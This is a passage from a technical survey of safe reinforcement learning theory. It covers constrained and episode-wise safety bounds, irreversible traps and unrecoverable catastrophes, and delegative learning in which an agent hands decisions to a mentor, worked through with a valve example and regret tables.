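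If the budget is meant to limit only the expected total number of catastrophes, weak regret is enough, because the alternating learner and the one that tosses a coin both average 0.001 catastrophes per episode. Strong regret is the better measure when each episode puts different people at risk, since extra caution with the next patient doesn't help one who has already received a dangerous treatment.

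To stop the oscillation, Müller and colleagues add a small reward for randomness in the policy and a small penalty on large values of the Lagrange multiplier (the weight on constraint violations), so that the policy and the multiplier settle. They prove that both strong regrets grow no faster than K^0.93, the first sublinear bound of this kind for an efficient algorithm that updates the policy and multiplier together. Methods based on linear programming already achieve √K, but they are hard to use on large problems.

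K^0.93 is a slow rate. For a million episodes, it is about 380,000, compared with 1,000 for √K. The bound implies that at most about K^0.93/ε episodes can exceed the budget by ε or more. For ε = 0.1, this limit is lower than the total number of episodes only after roughly 200 trillion episodes, even ignoring constant factors.

In simulations on a random problem with five states, the standard method kept violating the constraint throughout the run, while the new method's oscillations died down. These runs used settings chosen by experiment, because the theorem's settings would have needed very many episodes to show a benefit.

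Even strong regret allows some unsafe episodes. Müller and colleagues note that this is unavoidable without further assumptions, because a learner can't know that an action is unsafe before anyone has tried it. A safe policy known in advance gives the learner some of that missing knowledge.

### Larger problems

OptPess-LP solves a linear program that grows with the number of states, so it can't handle very large problems. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by assuming that transition probabilities, reward and harm are all linear in d known features of the state and action. The amount of computation then depends on d instead of the number of states.

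The algorithm gives each action a probability that rises with an optimistic estimate of its reward plus λ times a pessimistic estimate of its safety. It uses binary search to find a small λ that keeps the policy within the budget. If even a very large λ fails, it follows the safe policy, which happens in only about d³H⁴/(τ − p₀)² × log K episodes.

With high probability, no episode exceeds the budget, and regret is at most about √(d⁵H⁸K) / (τ − p₀), plus a term proportional to 1/(τ − p₀)². The analysis assumes for simplicity that the learner knows the reward and harm of every action in every state and must learn only the transitions.

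Kitamura and colleagues also cite a lower bound for bandits, of order √(AK) or 1/(τ − p₀)², whichever is larger. When the gap τ − p₀ is 0.001, the second term is a million. The learner at the valve lost only about 250 because it learned everything from a single opening. It is still not known whether the √K term must also grow as the gap shrinks.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, extend the approach to robots, whose positions and movements vary continuously. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy that comes from a simulator or from old data. Before each action it adds up

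- the harm so far in this episode, and
- a pessimistic forecast of the harm that would follow if the learner took the action and the cautious policy then took over.

If the sum is below the budget, the learner takes the action. Otherwise the cautious policy takes over.

This tally suits harm that builds up gradually, such as wear on a motor. With a single catastrophe, the harm so far is zero until the catastrophe happens, so safety depends entirely on the forecast.

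Between real episodes, SOOPER trains in a learned model of the environment. A simulated episode ends whenever the cautious policy would have taken over, and the learner then receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have earned from there. This encourages the learner to find safe ways of doing better than the cautious policy. The learner also receives a bonus for visiting situations where the model is uncertain, which encourages it to collect the data that will permit bolder policies.

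Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode's expected harm stays within the budget and regret over N episodes is at most of order Γ^3.5 × √N, where Γ measures how much can be learned from the data about the environment's dynamics. The bound is sublinear only if Γ grows more slowly than about the seventh root of N, which requires quite smooth dynamics. The proofs also assume Gaussian noise, known limits on how sharply the dynamics, reward and harm can change, and a cautious policy that is safe under every model the designers consider plausible.

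In experiments, SOOPER stayed within the budget on five simulated tasks where the dynamics differed from those used to train the cautious policy, and on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs, the car's reward rose to about twice that of the cautious policy. However, the practical version of SOOPER estimates its uncertainty from the disagreement between several neural networks, which the proofs don't cover. Harm in the simulations was generally measured as an average over 128 runs, so staying within the budget did not mean that every run was harmless.

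### Safety at every step

A stricter kind of constraint applies to every step. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, give each transition a danger level that must never exceed a fixed limit. The learner works backwards from the end of the episode and treats a state as safe only if some action there is sure to lead to another safe state, so that it never enters a state from which every continuation is dangerous.

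This requires more knowledge in advance. The learner must know a set of safe transitions to start from and which states could follow each action, but not how likely each one is. A driver, for example, would have to know that braking on ice can cause a skid. Shi and colleagues argue that no safe algorithm can have sublinear regret without this knowledge. Their algorithm uses it and has regret of order √K, again divided by a safety margin.

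The learner can extend its safe set because it receives a noisy reading of the danger level after every step, and the level depends linearly on known features. It can therefore use harmless transitions to estimate how close others would come to the limit. In the valve example, the learner gets no such reading, and nothing about a closed valve indicates what would happen if it were opened, so under this constraint the learner never opens it.

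In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) also require safety at every step. They argue that zero violation in expectation isn't enough when a single violation can cause damage. Their example is a Mars rover that can predict where each movement will take it but has to find out which places are safe. They assume that safety changes by at most a known amount per unit of distance, so a reading well within the limit shows that nearby places are safe too. The rover enters a new place only if it can also get back.

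With high probability, the rover never enters an unsafe state, and after a finite exploration phase its policy is close to the best one within the safe region. The paper gives no regret bound. With its experimental settings, the guarantee allows a shortfall of at least 16 in discounted reward, compared with a total of 100 for earning 1 at every step forever.

On a 40 × 40 grid of real Martian terrain, the algorithm had no violations and the older method it was compared with had one. The algorithm reportedly certified 1,979 states as safe and the older method 674, but the grid has only 1,600 squares, so that comparison is hard to interpret.

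The guarantees permit different behaviour in the valve example without inspections when τ = 0.001:

| Limit on harm | Prior knowledge | Regret | Opening the valve blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded total, with cancellation (OptPess-PrimalDual) | The harm that some safe policy achieves | order √K | Later caution can cancel it |
| Sublinear total, without cancellation (Müller and colleagues) | A safe policy exists | order K^0.93 | Adds 0.499 to the total each time |
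| Every episode within budget (OptPess-LP) | A safe policy and its harm | order √K | At most 0.2% of the time |
| Every step safe (Shi and colleagues) | Safe transitions and possible next states | order √K | Never |

### What a hidden state changes

All of these guarantees assume that the learner observes the state. If it can't, the safe policy is the easiest part of the setup to keep. As long as catastrophes are visible when they happen, the policy's designers can run it and count them without knowing the hidden states. If they see none in about 3,000 episodes, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the policy's catastrophe rate is below 0.001 per episode.

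Estimating the harm of other policies is much harder. OptPess-LP counts how often the learner has tried each action in each state, which is impossible when the learner can't see the state. Under a revealing condition, the margins on harm might have to grow by a factor of 1/α. The learner would then need 1/α² times as many episodes before it could leave the safe policy, or 100 times as many at α = 0.1. The permitted policies may also exclude the actions that reveal the state, in which case more episodes would not help.

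Partial observability also makes it harder to choose a policy. With 5 visible states, 3 actions and 10 steps, the linear program has about 150 variables. If the learner instead sees one of 5 observations at each step, its policy must cover about 190 billion possible histories by the tenth step.

SOOPER's fallback rule has a similar difficulty. The learner would have to forecast harm from a belief about the state, based on a model it is still learning, and the cautious policy would have to recover without seeing the state. Rules that keep the learner inside a safe set of states fail if a safe state and a dangerous one look the same, unless the learner takes only actions that are safe in both.

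Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a task where a moving cart has to swing up a pole, using camera images instead of direct measurements. SOOPER stayed within its budget. But it received three successive images at a time, which show how fast the cart and pole are moving, so little of the state was hidden.

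## What happens when a catastrophe cannot be undone by a new episode?

Most of the bounds so far depend on the environment resetting after each episode. If the rewards in an episode add up to between 0 and H, a ruined episode adds at most H to the regret, and the next one starts afresh. The learner can therefore accept a catastrophe in exchange for information and use that information to make up for the lost reward over enough later episodes. When the damage is permanent, it also ruins the later episodes in which the learner would have made up for the loss.

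### Two environments that no learner can tell apart in time

Suppose a run lasts T steps with no resets. At the first step, the learner chooses left or right and receives no reward. In environment L, going left leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and going right leads to 0, whatever the learner does afterwards. In environment R, the effects of the two actions are swapped.

Before its first choice, the learner has seen nothing that differs between L and R, so it goes left with the same probability q in both. The best policy earns T − 1 in either environment. The learner's regret is therefore

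- (1 − q)(T − 1) in L, and
- q(T − 1) in R.

The two regrets add up to T − 1, so the larger one is at least (T − 1)/2. A learner that tosses a coin achieves this minimum, with regret of exactly (T − 1)/2 in both environments. Its average regret per step stays close to 1/2 however long the run lasts.

The same problem is easy if the environment resets every ten steps. The learner tosses a coin to choose in the first episode, sees whether any reward follows, and chooses correctly from then on. Its total expected regret is 4.5, compared with 499,999.5 over a million steps without resets.

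The proof doesn't involve hidden states, so a revealing condition doesn't help. The learner may see the state perfectly and still not know what an untried action would do. No learner has low regret in both of these environments, which undercuts the premise of Clifton's claim about what a low-regret learner would have to do.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a version in which one action gives a reward of 1 and leaves the learner where it is, while the other traps it in a state where the reward is always 0. Again, a second environment swaps the two actions' effects. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried action might lead to paradise or to disaster, so the learner can neither ignore it nor risk trying it.

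Kosoy calls a state a *trap* if reaching it forces regret to grow linearly. To make this exact, she gives a reward n steps ahead the weight γⁿ, scales the total to lie between 0 and 1, and lets γ approach 1. An action enters a trap if it lowers the best total still achievable in this limit. By this definition, a permanent loss of 0.001 per step is a trap, but a single loss of 1,000 is not, because it becomes negligible over a long enough future. So some catastrophes are not traps, and a learner can enter a trap without anything happening at the time that looks catastrophic.

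### The valve with permanent loss

Now suppose a burst wrecks the plant, so the reward is 0 in that episode and every later one. The learner cannot inspect the valve. Someone who knew the code would still average a reward of 0.5 per episode, or K/2 over K episodes.

If the learner opens the valve blind in the first episode, the valve is sound half the time. The learner then earns 1, knows the code, and earns an average of 0.5 in each of the remaining K − 1 episodes. The other half of the time it earns nothing at all. Its expected total is

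½ × [1 + (K − 1)/2] = (K + 1)/4,

and its regret is K/2 − (K + 1)/4 = (K − 1)/4.

No learner can do better on average over the two codes. The learner gets no information while the valve is closed, so waiting to open it for the first time only wastes episodes. The lowest achievable regret is therefore linear in K.

When every episode had a new valve, opening one blind was worth the risk in a long enough run. Here the loss from a burst grows with K as fast as the benefit of knowing the code. The learner with the lowest regret takes a single 50% risk of losing everything, whether it has ten episodes left or ten million.

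It does so because a closed valve earns nothing. If leaving the valve closed earned 0.6 per episode and the best policy earned 0.8 on average, a learner that didn't know the code would do best never to open the valve. It would never cause a burst, but its regret would still grow linearly, by 0.2 per episode. So linear regret doesn't show whether a learner is reckless or careful.

### Assuming that every mistake can be repaired

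The usual way around the impossibility is to assume that the environment has no traps. In a *communicating* environment, the learner can get from any state to any other under some policy. A *weakly communicating* environment may also contain states that the learner eventually leaves for good under every policy, such as those in a start-up phase.

In the two-environment problem, this would mean that the zero-reward state has an exit. If the way back takes D steps, a wrong first choice loses about D in reward instead of T − 1, and regret can be sublinear. But an exit helps little if D is a large fraction of T, as when a repair takes twenty years and the plant runs for thirty. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) cites a lower bound on regret of order √(DSAT) when the learner can see the state. Here D is the *diameter*,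 the longest expected time to travel between two states by the best route. If D is 1% of T, √(DT) is already a tenth of T.

Leike and colleagues also define a more general *recoverability assumption*, which applies to partially observable environments. Suppose one learner follows the worst possible policy up to step t and then switches to the best one, while another follows the best policy from the beginning. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected future values goes to zero as t grows.

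These values are discounted, so the answer depends on how far ahead the learner looks. With a constant discount factor, the horizon stays the same length, so repairs would have to get faster and faster, which weakly communicating POMDPs don't guarantee in general. If the horizon keeps growing, repairs only have to get faster relative to the horizon, and these POMDPs do guarantee that. For example, if step t has weight e^(−√t)/√t, the horizon grows roughly as √t, and a 100-step repair uses up about a tenth as much of the horizon at step one million as at step 10,000.

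Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling, another name for posterior sampling, has sublinear regret under this assumption and some conditions on the discounting. The theorem covers any countable list of environments that includes the true one, but it gives no rate, so regret may stay high for any length of time before it starts to level off.

Without recoverability, even a learner that knows the environment can have linear regret if it discounts the future. Suppose it can take a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards, or nothing now and 0.1 at every later step. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the second option is worth only 0.9, so the learner takes the immediate reward. After a million steps, its regret is about 100,000.

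### Judging the learner from the state it has reached

Another way around the impossibility is to change what regret measures. Kosoy describes a version that compares the learner in each episode with the best policy starting from wherever the learner's earlier behaviour has left it. If the learner is already in a trap, the best policy does no better. Plaut and colleagues point out that a learner that enters Hell counts as successful under this measure, because all its later actions are equally good.

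In the valve example with permanent loss, this measure gives absurd results. A learner that opens the valve blind earns 0.5 on average in the first episode, the same as someone who knows the code. If the valve bursts, nobody could earn anything afterwards, so the learner has no further regret. If it doesn't burst, the learner knows the code and makes no more mistakes. Its total regret is therefore zero, while a learner that leaves the valve closed has a regret of K/2.

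The following table gives the expected regret over 10,000 episodes under the different assumptions.

| Effect of a burst, and how regret is measured | Opens blind in the first episode | Never opens |
|---|---|---|
| Costs 1,000, then a new valve | 500 | 5,000 |
| Stops all reward for the next 100 episodes, then a repair | 25 | 5,000 |
| Ends all later reward | about 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Ends all later reward, judged from the state reached | 0 | 5,000 |

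The chance of a burst is one half in every row of the middle column.

*Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction* (2023) partly repairs the measure. Each episode begins where the last one ended, and regret is still measured from that state. If the learner reaches a state that requires a rescue, somebody resets it, and it earns nothing for the rest of that episode. Resets are counted separately from regret, and the learner must keep both low, so it can't get low regret by staying in a bad state. This assumes that every episode has some policy that doesn't need a rescue, and that a rescue is possible, which isn't true when the learner has killed someone.

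### POMDP bounds for a single unbroken run

When the state is hidden, the reset also keeps errors in the learner's belief from building up over more than H steps. Without resets, an error in the model can distort the belief at every step, and each new belief is computed from the previous distorted one. A regret bound without resets therefore requires an assumption that limits both permanent losses and lasting errors in belief.

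*Online Learning for Unknown Partially Observable MDPs* (Jafarnia-Jahromi, Jain and Nayyar, 2021) assumes that the lowest achievable long-run average cost is the same whatever the learner's starting belief. This holds, for example, if the environment is weakly communicating. The assumption rules out the valve with permanent loss, because someone who knows the code can average 0.5 per episode in an intact plant but only 0 in a wrecked one.

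Their learner is given the observation probabilities and uses posterior sampling. It draws a new model at intervals because no reset marks the start of an episode. Its regret grows only as log T if the list of possible models is finite and any two of them give noticeably different predictions for the next observation after any history. Under the second condition, the learner gets evidence whatever it does, and the probability it assigns to wrong models falls exponentially. The valve example fails this condition too, because a learner that keeps the valve closed gets no evidence about the code. For a continuous range of models, the bound is of order T^(2/3), under two further technical assumptions.

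*Sublinear Regret for Learning POMDPs* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) assumes that every transition probability is at least some ε > 0, rather than assuming that the learner knows the observation probabilities. The environment can therefore move from any state to any other in a single step, whatever the learner does. Because the distant past then has little influence on the present state, old errors of belief fade quickly.

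This assumption is odd for safety because it excludes both traps and safe policies. Suppose ε = 0.001 and one of the states is a wrecked plant. The plant then repairs itself within 1,000 steps on average, even if the learner does nothing useful. But a working plant also has at least a 0.1% chance of being wrecked at every step, however careful the learner is. Even the optimal policy therefore causes catastrophes, and regret doesn't count those.

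The algorithm of Xiong and colleagues is also poorly suited to dangerous settings. It alternates between exploration phases, in which it takes every action a fixed number of times in a row regardless of earlier results, and exploitation phases. The kth exploitation phase lasts about √k steps, so T steps contain on the order of T^(2/3) phases of each kind. Over a million steps, exploration alone takes every action on the order of 10,000 times, including any already found to be disastrous. The algorithm's regret is still sublinear, of order T^(2/3) × √(log T).

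The square-root bound for a single run mentioned earlier, from *Achieving Õ(√T) Regret in Average-Reward POMDPs with Known Observation Models* (Russo, Metelli and Restelli, 2025), also requires that every action can lead from any state to any other. But it removes a restriction that some earlier methods needed to reach a similar rate, which was to compare the learner only with policies that take every action with at least some minimum probability. If one action is dangerous, all of those policies would keep risking catastrophe.

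Adding a separate limit on harm doesn't remove the need for an assumption of this kind. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) studies constrained problems without resets but still assumes weak communication. Its bound grows with the *span* of the long-run values, meaning how much better the best starting state is than the worst, for both the reward and the constrained quantity, so the guarantee is weaker when a bad state can do more lasting damage.

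### Why a learner that must become optimal everywhere destroys itself

If sublinear regret is impossible, we might require only that the learner eventually does as well as it can from wherever it is. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even this weaker requirement is dangerous if the learner must meet it in every environment.

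The setting includes every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, with no restarts and with rewards between 0 and 1. A learner is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every such environment, the gap between the best achievable value and the learner's own value goes to zero with probability 1. Both values are discounted averages of future reward, so they also lie between 0 and 1. They are measured from the learner's present position, so a learner in a trap easily meets this standard.

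The theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, which is that the learner's value never approaches 1, whatever it does. Cohen and colleagues call this *No Heaven*. The learner may receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but it can't forever stay close to the maximum for nearly all of its horizon. Under this assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible.

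An event is accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring from which a plan of fixed length would cause the event with at least a fixed probability. It becomes inaccessible once no such opportunity keeps recurring. If the event is the learner's own destruction, the learner ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because self-destruction requires so little that an advanced agent that can't find any way to do it must have lost most of its ability to act.

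The main step of the proof is that such a learner must try everything infinitely often. It works by contradiction:

1. Suppose the learner tries some plan only five times, although the situation in which it could try it keeps recurring.
2. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the sixth attempt, and then pays the maximum reward forever. A program could calculate this environment's probabilities too.
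3. The learner never makes the sixth attempt, so it sees and does the same things in both environments.
4. In the imagined environment, it keeps passing up a value of 1. By the No Heaven assumption, its own value stays below 1 by some margin. The gap therefore doesn't go to zero, and the learner isn't asymptotically optimal after all.

A learner that tries everything infinitely often also keeps trying any plan that could destroy it. Suppose each attempt has at least a 0.1% chance of destroying the learner. Its chance of surviving is then at most 37% after 1,000 attempts and at most about 0.005% after 10,000. With infinitely many attempts, it is zero.

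Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for learners whose gap goes to zero only on average over time. For these learners, the event happens or stops being *regularly* accessible, so opportunities may still recur, but more and more rarely.

This proof relies heavily on which environments the class includes. The learner has to allow for a heaven that opens only on the sixth attempt, or the six-millionth, even without any evidence for it. If the learner's designers could rule out such environments, the argument would fail at step 2. But that would require knowledge of the environment that the learner can't safely gain by trial and error.

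The theorem does not apply to a learner that simply maximises expected reward under its own beliefs, because such a learner can decide that an improbable heaven isn't worth looking for. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. A second action gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, with a 1/2 chance that this step never comes. Each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's. At the start, trying the second action once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the learner tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will never give 1 rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the learner stops trying it.

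The ideal long-run planner behind the low-regret view would behave this way. It gives up the guarantee of eventually acting optimally, and how well its caution works depends on its initial beliefs. Leike and colleagues cite a proof that a sufficiently bad prior can make such a learner follow almost any policy forever, as long as that policy yields some reward. In the valve example with permanent loss, a planner that starts out nearly certain that green means sound will open the valve at the first green light. If it is wrong, it has no second episode in which to use what it learned.

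Kosoy concludes that nobody can overcome traps without prior knowledge of the environment, and that much of this knowledge is too complex or intuitive to write down in advance. Kosoy, Cohen and colleagues, and Plaut and colleagues therefore let the learner ask a mentor while it acts.

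## Can a learner avoid traps by handing decisions to a mentor?

Kosoy calls her version of learning with a mentor *delegative reinforcement learning*. At each step, the learner either picks an action itself or *delegates* the choice to the mentor. The action has the same effect whoever takes it, and the learner sees both the mentor's choice and the state that follows. There are no resets and the environment may contain traps, so no learner could guarantee low regret without the mentor.

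Delegating every step isn't a solution either, because the mentor may be poor at the task. The learner has to find out when it can safely act alone and do better than the mentor.

### What the mentor has to do

Kosoy's theorem requires two things of the mentor in every state:

- It never takes an action that enters a trap.
- It takes an action that is optimal in the long run with a probability greater than some ε > 0.

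She calls such a mentor *ε-sane*. In the valve example with permanent loss, suppose the mentor knows the code and never opens a cracked valve but, out of caution, opens a sound one only 10% of the time. Its average reward is 0.05 per episode, compared with 0.5 for the best policy. It still meets both conditions for any ε below 0.1, because leaving a sound valve closed loses only one reward.

### How the learner decides when to delegate

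The learner starts with a list of N hypotheses, each with probability 1/N. Every hypothesis describes both the environment and the mentor, so it gives the transition probabilities and also the probability of each mentor action in each state. The learner can see the state and knows the reward of each state. It then does the following:

1. Draw one hypothesis at random according to the current probabilities, and keep it for a fixed number of steps, L.
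2. At each step, find the action that is optimal in the long run under the drawn hypothesis.
3. Take this action if the mentor might take it under every hypothesis still on the list. If there is even one hypothesis under which the mentor would never take it, delegate.
4. Update the probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, after a delegation, the mentor's action.
5. Drop every hypothesis whose probability is below a threshold η, and rescale the others. If the drawn hypothesis is among those dropped, spend the rest of the interval on actions that the mentor might take under every remaining hypothesis, and delegate when there are none.

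This is posterior sampling with a safety check in step 3. The check works because the mentor never enters a trap. As long as the true hypothesis is on the list, any action that passes the check is one the real mentor might take, so it can't be a trap. The learner doesn't need to have seen the mentor take it. Kosoy's rule is therefore more permissive than Cohen and colleagues suggest when they describe her learner as repeating only what it has seen the mentor do in the same state.

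Take the cautious mentor above, with the two codes as hypotheses and η = 0.01. Suppose the learner first draws "green means sound" and the interval is long. At a red light it leaves the valve closed, which the mentor might do under either code, so it doesn't delegate. At a green light it would open the valve, but the mentor would never do that if red means sound, so the learner delegates.

If the mentor opens the valve, the learner can rule out the other code and needs no more help. If the mentor leaves it closed, the learner gets only weak evidence that the valve is cracked, since the mentor always leaves a cracked valve closed but also leaves a sound one closed 90% of the time. After the mentor has left the valve closed at 44 green lights, the probability that green means sound falls below 0.01, and the learner drops that code.

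Kosoy describes dropping hypotheses as a calculated risk. If green means sound, there is about a 1% chance that the mentor leaves 44 valves in a row closed, in which case the learner drops the true code and eventually opens a cracked valve. The learner draws the true code first only half the time, so its overall chance of opening a cracked valve this way is about 0.5%, compared with 50% for a learner that opens the valve blind. On average it delegates about 27 times.

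The learner accepts some risk of dropping the true hypothesis because random evidence seldom rules out a hypothesis completely. If it kept every hypothesis with a positive probability, a hypothesis with a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true could make it delegate forever. Kosoy shows that the chance of ever dropping the true hypothesis, averaged over the hypotheses, is at most η(N − 1).

The threshold also limits the number of delegations. The learner delegates only when the remaining hypotheses, each with probability at least η, make different predictions about the mentor. Each delegation therefore gives the learner, on average, information at least proportional to ηε. The learner's initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N / (ηε).

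### The bounds on regret and delegations

With Kosoy's discount weights γⁿ, the learner looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. Let α now stand for 1 − γ. With everything else fixed, she proves that

- total regret is at most of order α^(−3/4), and
- the number of delegations is of order α^(−1/4).

The learner may delegate more often than this, but rarely by a large factor. The probability that it delegates more than k × α^(−1/4) times is at most of order 1/k + α^(1/4).

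Multiplying total regret by α gives regret as a share of the largest possible total reward, which lets us compare different horizons. This share is of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), which is 0.01 at γ = 1 − 10⁻⁸.

| Horizon, 1/(1 − γ) | Total regret | Regret as a share of the maximum | Delegations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 steps | 1,000 | 10% | 10 |
| 100 million steps | 1 million | 1% | 100 |
| 1 trillion steps | 1 billion | 0.1% | 1,000 |

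These figures leave out all the constants, and the constants are large. In full, the bound on the share is

C × N^(3/2) × [ln N × (1/ε + A) × (t + 1)]^(1/4) × (1 − γ)^(1/4),

where C is an unspecified constant, A is the number of actions and t measures how much a mistake that isn't fatal can cost. The factor N^(3/2) alone is about 32 for ten hypotheses. With 22 hypotheses it passes 100, so at a horizon of 100 million steps the bound exceeds the largest possible regret. Ten times as many hypotheses require a horizon about a million times as long for the same guarantee. Kosoy expects that bounds in terms of the number of states and actions are possible, but leaves them for later work.

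The exponent 1/4 comes from balancing four kinds of loss. The learner may drop the true hypothesis, which adds a term proportional to η. Changing plans at each new draw can also cause a loss, which adds a term proportional to 1/L. Following wrong hypotheses adds √(αL/η), and delegating to a mediocre mentor adds αL/η². If η shrinks as α^(1/4) and L grows as α^(−1/4), all four terms shrink as α^(1/4).

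The result partly supports the view that low regret brings safety. With resets, a learner could have sublinear regret and still cause more and more catastrophes. A trap, however, removes a fixed share of all future reward, so the loss grows with the horizon. If every trap removes at least a share d of the maximum reward, the chance of entering one is roughly at most the regret, as a share of that maximum, divided by d. If regret is sublinear, this chance therefore approaches zero as the horizon grows.

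But the bound goes to zero slowly. Ignoring constant factors, it allows about a 1% chance of falling into even a trap that loses everything when the horizon is 100 million steps. Lowering that chance to one in a million would require a horizon of 10²⁴ steps.

### Tuning the learner to its horizon

A learner that takes calculated risks can have sublinear regret, even though any fixed chance of entering a trap makes regret grow linearly. A reader called Tom objected to this in the comments on an earlier forum post by Kosoy, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The mentor in that post makes random errors, so it enters a trap with some positive probability. Tom argued that a learner that relies on this mentor must also risk entering a trap, so its regret should be linear.

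Kosoy replied that this would be true of a single fixed policy judged over increasingly long periods. Her theorems instead allow a different policy for each horizon t. If the chance of entering a trap is p(t), the expected loss is about p(t) × t, which is sublinear as long as p(t) goes to zero.

In the valve example, with η fixed at 0.01, the 0.5% chance of wrecking the plant adds about 24 to regret over 10,000 episodes and about 2,400 over a million. For a million episodes, the learner could instead set η to one in a million. It would then wait for 132 closed valves before dropping a code, which would lose about 70 in reward on average, but the risk of wrecking the plant would add only 0.25 to regret.

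A learner with a longer horizon is therefore more careful and asks for more help. But its designers have to choose the horizon in advance, and the guarantee doesn't cover a system that runs much longer than planned. Restarting the algorithm with longer and longer horizons, a common trick when K is unknown, doesn't help here because the first short run already carries a fixed chance of permanent loss.

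### When the learner can't see the whole state

*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* comes closer to covering partial observability than the later theorem. Each observation may depend on the entire history, so POMDPs are included. The learner knows neither the environment nor the reward function, and only the mentor sees the rewards. The set of hypotheses can be countably infinite. If one of the hypotheses is true, the learner's share of the best achievable reward goes to 1 as the horizon grows.

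This generality requires a much better mentor, one that prefers better actions in every situation. The strength of this preference, measured by a parameter β(t), must grow faster than t^(2/3). In Kosoy's example, one action enters a trap, one earns 0 and one earns 1. In the borderline case β(t) = t^(2/3), with t = 1 million, β(t) is 10,000 and the mentor enters the trap with a probability of about e^(−10,000) per step. But it chooses the action that earns 1 only about 1% more often than the one that earns 0, because a single reward is a very small part of the total. On its own, this mentor would earn only about half of the possible reward.

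The learner doesn't know at first which action is which. It delegates on the order of t^(2/3) times, or 10,000 here, to find out which action the mentor prefers, and then always takes that one.

Another comment on the post explains where the exponent 2/3 comes from. Suppose the learner acts alone whenever its expected loss, as a share of the total, is below t^(−1/x)/β, and delegates otherwise. Over t steps, it loses up to t^(1−1/x)/β by acting alone. It also delegates about t^(2/x) times and loses about 1/β each time, for a total of about t^(2/x)/β. The two losses are equal at x = 3, where both are t^(2/3)/β, so they go to zero only if β grows faster than t^(2/3).

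The mentor in effect has to know the true environment. Kosoy considers this assumption unrealistic but doesn't think it can simply be dropped, because low regret is impossible if nobody can tell in advance which actions lead to traps. She also considers a mentor that has only beliefs about the environment. If the learner is right to treat those beliefs as well calibrated, it ends up doing about as well as the best policy given those beliefs. A mentor at the valve that was unsure of the code could therefore pass on its caution, but couldn't tell the learner which valves to open.

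The theorem also allows for *corruption*, for example when someone sabotages the channel between mentor and learner or manipulates the mentor. It assumes that it is possible to avoid corruption for a long time without giving up much reward. It also assumes that the mentor acts as if the learner would do the worst possible thing once corruption occurred, and Kosoy admits that this second assumption is generally much too strong.

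In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017), Kosoy weakened the requirements on the mentor and introduced an early version of the ε-sane mentor. But the learner then has to see the rewards, and its regret over a horizon of n steps grows as n^(3/4) instead of n^(2/3). Ignoring constants, that is a regret of 1 million instead of about 215,000 over 100 million steps.

The environment must also have finitely many states. The learner doesn't have to see them directly, but each hypothesis must include a rule for computing the state from past actions and observations. The theorem covers a POMDP only in special cases, such as when the learner's belief can take only finitely many values. If inspections of the valve are right 85% of the time and the learner can repeat them without limit, there are infinitely many possible beliefs, so the theorem doesn't apply. Kosoy thought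 the result would extend to many more environments, but not to all.

### Catastrophes that are already on their way

An ε-sane mentor must already be able to avoid every catastrophe. Kosoy pointed out that this makes the theory unsuitable for one of its most important uses, building an AI system to prevent a catastrophe that its human operators can't prevent themselves. If every step before someone acts carries a small chance of disaster, any delay counts as an irreversible mistake, which the mentor isn't allowed to make.

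Kosoy then extended the theory to cover this case. She divides the uncorrupted states into dangerous ones, where a catastrophe may happen at any step, and safe ones, where someone has removed the danger. In safe states the mentor must still avoid all traps. In dangerous states its actions may lose long-term value at a small rate, as long as it takes the next step of a successful plan with probability above ε.

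In her example, entering the right n-digit binary code ends the danger, and confirming a wrong one causes the catastrophe. The mentor types and deletes digits at random. When the full correct code appears, the mentor recognises it and confirms it with probability ε. It almost never confirms a wrong code. With 40 digits, the mentor alone would need on the order of a trillion steps to succeed. The catastrophe happens after about 100 million on average, so the mentor is almost certain to fail without help. A learner with a short list of candidate codes can type each one and let the mentor decide whether to confirm it.

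Let d be the chance of catastrophe per step in a dangerous state, and m the expected number of steps that the best plan needs to remove the danger. In the cases of most interest, Kosoy's bound on regret, as a share of the maximum, is of order

d × m^(1/4) × α^(−3/4).

At a horizon of 100 million steps, this is useful only if d is well below one in a million. The danger therefore has to develop slowly compared with the time the learner needs to learn. In the code example, the bound on the chance of catastrophe is of order n^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, that is 40% for a 40-digit code, and it falls to 1% only at 100 million digits. The true chance is probably far lower, since a learner with ten candidates could try them all in thousands of steps, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

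### The Mentee agent

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called *Mentee*, which considers the same very general class of computable environments as their theorem about self-destruction. It also has a list of possible mentor policies, which must include the mentor's actual policy.

Mentee is more likely to ask for help when it expects to learn more from it. For every number of steps m, it calculates how much it expects to learn about the environment and the mentor if the mentor acts for m steps. It combines these amounts into a probability of asking, giving less weight to longer periods. When it doesn't ask, it follows the policy with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs.

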